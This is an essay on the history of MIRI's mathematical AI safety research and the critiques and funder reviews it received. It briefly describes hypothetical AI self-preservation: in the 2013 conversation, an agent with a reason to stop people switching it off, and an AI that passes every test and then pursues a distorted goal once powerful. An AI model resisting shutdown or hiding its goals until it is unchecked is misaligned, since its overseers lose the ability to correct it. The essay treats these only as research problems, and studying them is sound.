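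They proposed that a system should give every sentence a probability, written P(φ), and be able to talk about those probabilities. They required it to know its own probabilities in the following sense. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(‘φ’) < b) = 1.

Under the reflection principle, if the system gives a sentence a probability between 60% and 70%, it also gives 100% probability to the statement that the sentence's probability is in that range. The principle applies to any range, however narrow, but not to an exact value, and the result depends on that restriction.

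Yudkowsky (2013), in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, explained why with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Suppose the system gives it 20%. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that its probability is below 30%, which is what the sentence says, so it should give the sentence 100%. If it gives the sentence 40% instead, it is certain that the sentence is false and should give it zero. The only remaining value is 30%, where the system is certain that its probability is between 29.99% and 30.01% but uncertain which side of 30% it is on. It assigns a 30% chance to being slightly under and a 70% chance to being slightly over, which is consistent with giving the sentence 30%.

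The four still had to show that one assignment of probabilities can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once, and they used a fixed-point theorem to do so. A simpler theorem of the same family guarantees that if someone lays a map of a country on the ground inside that country, some point on the map lies exactly above the place it represents. In the proof, each assignment of probabilities is matched with the set of assignments that describe it correctly. The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly.

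Christiano brought the idea to the November 2012 workshop. According to Yudkowsky, the group spent the week proving that one version after another could not work, and found a promising one the day after the workshop was due to end. He said that without their interest in self-modifying AI, they would have stopped at the failures, with only "another batch of impossibility results". This is a good argument that the institute's concerns could lead to interesting mathematics, but Yudkowsky was one of the participants.

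The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it, which an AI would need. The group developed the theory so that a machine could approve its successor, but Yudkowsky said they had not worked out whether it allows this.

A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found another gap by asking how an agent would use such probabilities to choose between options. Suppose the sentence G says "G has a probability below 10%", and the system gives G a probability of 10%. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. Since G has a 90% chance of being false, A is worth 9 on average. But the reflection principle allows an agent to be certain that it will choose B. Such an agent gives almost no probability to choosing A, so it may also believe that if it did choose A, G would probably be true. On that belief A is worth less than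 5, so the agent chooses B, as it expected. Another participant had run into similar problems and concluded that the principle was too weak to guide decisions of this kind without further insight.

### What the mathematicians contributed

Baez described the draft in a post on Google+, Google's social network at the time. Other users reshared the post 26 times, and he followed it with a longer article on his blog. Neither he nor Gowers worked in AI safety or had any reason to flatter the institute. Their attention was evidence that the subject interested good mathematicians, though commenting on a draft is a much smaller commitment than refereeing it.

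The most useful response came from a Less Wrong reader who found that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial. It covered only sentences that don't mention probabilities, so the system could satisfy the principle by giving each of them a probability of 0 or 1. The researchers agreed that the printed statement was too weak, but said it was missing a prime mark and that the proof established the stronger claim. They promised a corrected version. Other readers asked why the principle runs in only one direction. One of the researchers explained that the system can express that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70% but not that it is exactly 70%, and compared this to the way programmers avoid exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

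Less Wrong readers supplied the sort of criticism that quartz and Karnofsky had found missing, probably faster than a journal would have. As in the Polymath Project, readers and authors agreed about what would count as a mistake. Some sceptics were impressed. One wrote, "Honestly, I'd never thought that SI/MIRI would deliver anything scientifically noteworthy" (correcting a spelling mistake). Another found the work interesting as mathematics but could not see its relevance to AI safety.

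The institute was less careful with a second claim from the same workshop. In early March, MIRI (2013) announced that the approach also gave a new version of set theory, strong enough for ordinary mathematics, in which any property defines a set. Mathematicians gave up on that rule over a century ago because it leads to contradictions, such as the one that arises from the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, so a specialist who read only this announcement would have had good reason to be suspicious. Later that month Yudkowsky wrote that the set theory was at an even earlier stage than the rest and "could easily not work out at all".

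"Definability of Truth" had not passed peer review by the end of 2013. qmaurmann still called it a preprint in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (August 2014).

### Programs that cooperate by reading each other's code

The third result uses Löb's theorem to make programs trust each other. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do:

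| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 points each | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
| **You defect** | You get 3, the other gets 0 | 1 point each |

Whatever the other player does, you get one more point by defecting. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 2. Players who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other's earlier behaviour, but this isn't possible in a single round.

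Now suppose the players are computer programs and each can read the other's source code before choosing. Game theorists had studied this case since the 1980s. The simplest solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies get 2 points each, and no opponent can exploit them. But two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one programmer has added a blank line.

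Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, had been working on a better approach, and participants in the April workshop developed it into "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma". Their basic program, FairBot, looks for a proof in the system T that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot finds a short proof and cooperates. If the opponent always defects, no such proof exists, provided that T proves only true things, so FairBot defects.

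It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and that depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. One might expect both searches to go round in circles until the programs give up and defect. Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

1. Let C be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose that T proves C. Then each FairBot, searching through proofs in T, will find a proof that the other one cooperates, and will cooperate itself. So C is true.
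3. Step 2 uses only the programs' source code, so T can carry it out. T therefore proves "if T proves C, then C".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves C.
5. So a proof of C exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The theorem was an obstacle for the program and its replacement because T could not prove "if T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe" without already proving the action safe. Here the programmers have made the corresponding statement true by design, since a proof of cooperation causes the cooperation, and the theorem then supplies the proof. The argument also works for FairBots with quite different code, because each program examines what the other does, not how its code is written. The argument as given assumes an unlimited search, but it also holds for programs that search only up to a fixed proof length, as long as the limit is high enough.

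FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as T proves only true things. But against a program that always cooperates, it gets 2 points when it could get 3 by defecting. The group designed a second program, PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program that always cooperates, and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The additional check needs a slightly stronger system than T, because proving that FairBot will defect means proving that FairBot's search for a proof will fail, and T can't prove that about its own proofs.

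The result requires both players to be programs that can see each other's actual code and have a great deal of computing time. People don't meet these conditions, and neither do most present-day computer systems. The result is about what is possible in principle between transparent machines.

This paper had the clearest route into academic work because it answered a question that game theorists already recognised. It too had not been refereed by the end of 2013. The group put it on arXiv in January 2014, and a shorter version appeared that summer at a workshop of AAAI, the main American AI conference. A workshop paper counts for much less than one in the conference's main proceedings, but AI researchers from outside the institute's circle ran the workshop.

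### How new the mathematics was

Muehlhauser found earlier academic work on every open problem in Friendly AI that Yudkowsky had described. His list of work on cooperation between similar agents ran from 1966 to 2012. His list on safe self-improvement included Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Bas Steunebrink, who had worked on this with Schmidhuber, attended the Oxford workshop.

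Muehlhauser thought that none of the earlier work had solved the problems, but he took it as a sign that researchers could do much of the institute's work within ordinary academic fields, without mentioning Friendly AI. He may have been right about the future, but the existence of that work also means that Yudkowsky could have connected his theory to the literature years sooner. Muehlhauser added that, in his experience, people who treated the problems only as mathematics could spend all day on something very close to what the institute needed and still produce nothing useful to it.

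He judged that MIRI had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012. For the earlier period he counted a few non-technical documents, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. For 2013 he counted two short papers on philosophy and decision theory, the three main results and the seven reports from December. The comparison is his own impression, but the list supports it. He also said that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than the workshops made that year, but outsiders could not check this.

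The mathematics did not add to MIRI's refereed output in 2013. The journal papers and book chapters listed in MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) all belong to kinds of research that it had decided to prioritize less. Some delay was normal because mathematics takes time to write up, and the December group tried to shorten the delay by drafting reports during the workshop and in the days after. Fallenstein (2013), in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, called the reports quick and somewhat dirty and suggested that readers start with Baez's blog post on the workshop's main themes.

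Speed did not address the complaint Muehlhauser heard most often from the leading researchers he wanted to work with, that the institute's work was not formal enough or would take more effort to understand than they were willing to spend. As an example, he cited a recorded conversation with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, who had attended the April workshop and so knew the material better than most.

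## Did the new work satisfy the critics?

The new work satisfied Sinick, who withdrew his criticisms in early 2014, but not Karnofsky. Karnofsky later came to share much of MIRI's concern about AI. By the end of 2017 the organisation he ran had recommended $4.25 million in grants to MIRI, though it doubted that MIRI's research was useful. The outside experts the organisation asked to read MIRI's papers mostly thought them competent but unremarkable.

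### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Amodei, who was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another that MIRI had a bad strategy. He admitted that he did not really know what it was doing or why.

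He asked whether the mathematics would directly help make AI safe and whether it was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of handing finished results to some AGI project that was about to destroy the world. The builders, he said, would have to care about safety from the start, far more than AI researchers then did. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do research rather than to influence others.

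Steinhardt doubted that AI researchers regarded a system's reasoning about itself as an important problem, and that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Yudkowsky said that Löb's theorem was not a big obstacle to building AI and that a future theory might never run into it. MIRI had chosen it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say this several times and had taken it to mean that the obstacle was real but minor. He had only skimmed "Tiling Agents", which Yudkowsky said gave an example of a way round it.

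This answer fits MIRI's reason for turning to mathematics, but it is also a partial concession to the complaint about relevance, because a problem chosen for its clarity may have little to do with making AI safe. Yudkowsky thought researchers would probably still learn something from the work about how systems can reason about themselves, but he accepted that they might not.

The two sides also disagreed about when to do the research. Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that people had almost no chance of solving it without much better AI tools, so theorists should wait for those tools. Yudkowsky answered that by then progress might be too fast to leave time for the work, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe themselves.

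Steinhardt preferred statistical tests of how a system behaves. Yudkowsky accepted such tests for the conditions they covered, but argued that an AI would meet new conditions once it became far more intelligent than people. He gave the example of an AI that makes people smile. At first it can do this only by making them happy, so it passes every test, but once it is powerful enough it covers the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt thought that an AI with such a poor grasp of happiness would not work well enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and smiles, and that its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. His reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show how often real training methods would produce such a goal, and nobody in the discussion could test that.

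One exchange is relevant to how closely Yudkowsky followed the field. He said that neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, were still around but had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the older networks, and that he thought researchers were more willing to inspect the workings of the newer deep ones. Steinhardt called the newer ones a rebranding.

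### Could academics do the work?

Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky how he thought he compared with academics, and suggested one advantage himself, "cause neutrality", meaning the habit of choosing a problem for its importance. Yudkowsky said there were perhaps five other things like it. The one he named was attacking your own designs, which cryptographers learn to do but people who proposed ways to make AI friendly hardly ever did. He said that as a beginner he had rejected about ten of his own theories before arriving at *Creating Friendly AI*, and that this one was "also crap". The institute had listed that document among its foundational publications two years earlier.

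Karnofsky thought self-criticism was so normal in research that academics would apply it to Friendly AI once they took the subject seriously. Amodei said Yudkowsky's argument was circular, because all of his evidence that he had an unusual skill came from Friendly AI, and they were partly debating whether people should think about that subject in his way. Amodei asked for an example from another field, and Yudkowsky did not give one. He said that he was not claiming a special gift, only reporting that almost nobody else was making progress, and that he would accept he had been wrong about this if the National Security Agency turned out to have a more advanced project. This was a modest answer, but Karnofsky still had no achievement in another field by which to judge Yudkowsky, as in 2011.

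Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and proposed that it become an academic field "like string theory". Yudkowsky said he would find this more attractive if he could see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unsafe one five years earlier. Karnofsky thought governments and scientists had shown restraint with other dangerous technologies. Muehlhauser was puzzled by the disagreement, because he saw much of his daily work as trying to interest academics. Karnofsky replied that MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI, and less with whichever academics would pay attention to it.

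Steinhardt and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to interest academics. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published the following January, they said a plain English description of a problem was enough, because academics know how to turn a problem into mathematics. Yudkowsky said he had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else could work on it.

They then tested this on a problem Yudkowsky suggested, which was to design an AI that pursues a goal but does not stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt proposed a program that checks an input at regular intervals and halts when it reads a one. Yudkowsky objected that the program had no goals. An agent trying to stack blocks as high as possible would build a shorter stack if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to prevent that, and he wanted a design in which the agent had no such reason. Steinhardt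 said he understood the problem only after a long discussion. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a brief description might not be enough, though Steinhardt had understood the problem without Yudkowsky solving any of it.

In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger barrier than the number of unfamiliar ideas researchers had to learn. According to MIRI (2014), he would begin with the harm that badly engineered systems cause and people's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser had already drafted a piece along those lines but said some people were not excited by the approach.

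### Sinick's note and a new director

On 24 February 2014 Sinick added a note to one of his 2010 posts, saying that the institute had "evolved substantially" since then and that the post's criticisms did not apply to MIRI in its current form. In the post he had argued that the institute could not be confident that AI deserved priority, because it had never compared AI numerically with other threats to humanity. He had also warned against trusting people's plans for saving the world just because they were brilliant. His example was Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, whose ideas on the subject he thought badly misguided.

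Sinick did not say which changes had persuaded him. Theorems about self-reference do not provide the comparison he had asked for, so he may have been responding more to how Muehlhauser ran the institute and presented its claims.

In 2015 Nate Soares, the former Google programmer who had attended the December 2013 workshop, succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director. Answering questions online as So8res, he said that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes" and referred readers to Karnofsky's 2012 critique. He expected the biggest change under his leadership to be more contact with mainstream academics. MIRI's leaders thus accepted much of the criticism of its past. This did not show whether its newer research was good, and outside experts had not yet examined much of it.

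### The reviews of 2016

In 2010 Kruel looked for a third-party examination of the institute's work and found none. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and whose executive director was Karnofsky, did one in 2016 to decide whether to support MIRI.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months and examined five of them. It wanted the selection to favour newer staff because it was trying to learn what an additional researcher would contribute. Four of the results concerned how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, a subject of the 2013 workshops. The fifth was about software that reasons about its own proofs.

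Seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the papers as outsiders. Most papers had two of these reviewers, but the paper on self-reasoning software had only one because so few people were qualified. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers also read each paper. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, so it presented that result in person to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who was now on Open Philanthropy's staff.

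The outsiders mattered because many of the others knew MIRI well. Dewey had been one of its research associates. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, was among the supporters Shulman had named in 2011. Of the four advisers, Christiano had worked with MIRI, while Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against its strategy in 2013. The fourth was Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher.

Overall, both groups of reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy and its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought that a student with a supervisor would do substantially better. This supports one part of the old criticism. MIRI's researchers could do original technical work, but they were less productive than they might have been with the guidance a university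 provides.

The comparison is an impression of five selected results, so it does not measure MIRI's whole output. Soares had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made progress. MIRI's staff later said that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper they had sent that was written for academics. One critic thought MIRI had made a surprising mistake by submitting weaker papers when people already doubted the technical quality of its work.

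One outside reviewer made a criticism similar to that of 2010. The reviewer, quoted in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, called MIRI's researchers "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer was enthusiastic about the general subject, however, and advised taking the remark with a large pinch of salt. The reviewer had not looked closely at MIRI's other papers.

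Soares answered that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit the field's usual methods, because some might be easy problems that nobody had tried. He agreed with the reviewers that two of the papers were not compelling on their own. One gave a method for assigning probabilities that respects the logical relations between statements, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 100%. The other gave a method for learning from patterns, so that after seeing many digits of π, someone would consider a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3. Simple ways of doing these two things did not work together, and the attempt to combine them led to the fifth result, "logical induction". His explanation was reasonable, but the reviewers could not judge the papers by a result that almost none of them had seen.

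### Good work on the wrong problem?

The reviewers made an exception for a paper that Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar presented at a 2015 conference on proof-checking software. Fallenstein and Kumar returned to the problem of a program that has to approve its own successor. They built a version of the descending sequence of logical systems in working software for HOL, a widely used logic. The user could choose the number of levels by making a stronger assumption about the existence of very large infinite sets.

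The reviews of this paper, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), show how far a judgement of quality can differ from one of relevance:

| Reviewer | Quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Outside expert | About 20 people in the world could begin such a project at once; "exceptionally well-written" | An important step towards analysing software that reasons about itself, but not yet tried on a real program |
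| First adviser | Did not feel qualified to judge, but thought it a good solution to a natural problem | About as promising as other proposals for AI safety; probably not a serious problem for practical systems |
| Second adviser | The most impressive MIRI work this adviser knew | Less promising than usual, because AI systems probably won't reason mainly by proving theorems |

The paper gives some support to both sides of the argument about credentials. Fallenstein was a mathematics student when the institute made her a research associate in 2011, and by 2015 she was co-writing work that few specialists could have done. The outside expert thought that someone with the right background could complete the software in well under a year, so the scarce thing was the combination of skills. Soares said that MIRI had chosen the paper mainly for Kumar's contribution, and Kumar was a major contributor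 to the HOL software.

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if machines transformed the world within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Deep learning has dominated AI since 2016, which makes this objection more serious now.

Soares did not expect practical AI systems to work by logic, and said nobody at MIRI wanted to build them out of theorem provers. He used logic because it was the best available tool for describing a reasoner with limited time. If practical systems used shortcuts to approximate a method with a basic flaw, they would probably have the flaw too. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to make a very intelligent machine safe without understanding how it reasons, and whether basic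 research could change which kind of AI came first.

In 2017 Dewey estimated a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help in building safe AI, after allowing for other approaches. He knew of no case in which a complete theoretical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and he thought it more promising to train systems on human examples and feedback. Soares pointed to the mathematics of probability, which machine-learning researchers use to justify and evaluate their methods. He also compared early design mistakes in AI to a small decision about how the C programming language stores text, which still causes security holes decades later.

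Dewey also considered whether researchers ignored MIRI's theory for social reasons, as its defenders had long suspected. He thought this had happened in philosophy. The few philosophers he knew to have studied MIRI's decision theory seriously had convinced him it was a major advance, yet it had few supporters in the profession. He was less willing to explain AI researchers' response this way. The reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised some of them, so they were not simply dismissing an outsider. Their reviews are stronger evidence than Kruel had in 2010, when most of the silent experts had probably not read the institute's work.

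Researchers had meanwhile shown much more interest in some of MIRI's other topics. Stuart Russell had made matching an AI's goals to human values a central theme of his research. His colleagues and students were writing papers on AI that lets people correct it, the subject Yudkowsky had tried to explain to Steinhardt in 2013. MIRI had found problems here that academics thought worth solving, though they didn't adopt its mathematics.

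### Why Open Philanthropy paid anyway

Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have met most of its needs and let it hire four to six more researchers. In August 2016 it recommended $500,000 instead, the largest grant MIRI had ever received, according to MIRI (2016). Good Ventures' announcement, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), repeated that Open Philanthropy had "strong reservations" about the research.

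The reasons for the grant show how far Karnofsky had moved since 2012, when he thought the distinction between friendly and unfriendly AI would probably prove irrelevant and advised donors to withhold their money. His organisation now considered the risks of advanced AI an "outstanding cause", and conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to work on them. It credited MIRI with describing the problem of an AI's values publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. The advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for this.

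Tallinn had similarly told Karnofsky in 2011 that the institute's greatest contribution was pointing out the problem. Karnofsky now agreed, but he did not accept that its researchers were the right people to solve the problem. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's unusual approach because so few people worked on AI safety, and it was unsure of its own technical judgement. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of its advisers.

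Open Philanthropy's reservations included two old complaints. MIRI still had limited contact with mainstream academics, and only one recently hired staff member had much practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often led AI researchers to dismiss the problem, or to avoid it for fear of association with MIRI. In 2010, Sinick had made a similar complaint about the institute's public statements, and the new mathematics had not resolved it.

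The second grant came sooner than planned and was much larger. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

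This was close to the impressive endorsement that Karnofsky had found missing in 2012, and it came from a specialist who had examined a particular result. But it was one anonymous opinion, and Open Philanthropy said it would not normally give so much on that basis alone. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical that the research was valuable, though it had become more confident that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

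### The credentials question in 2025 and 2026

MIRI has since moved away from the kind of work the reviewers examined. In 2013 it had shifted from outreach to technical research, but in 2024 it gave priority to policy and public outreach because it thought technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. A reader who commented on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge had the skills for it. Earlier doubts about the institute's qualifications had concerned mathematics.

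In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers arguing that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods. Yudkowsky still has no degree, and such books do not go through academic peer review, so this one does not meet the pre-2014 demand for refereed work. That demand was strongest when the institute was asking donors to trust a small team to design a safe AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are now asking readers to accept a warning, which readers can compare with the views of many qualified researchers who study the same danger and disagree about its size.
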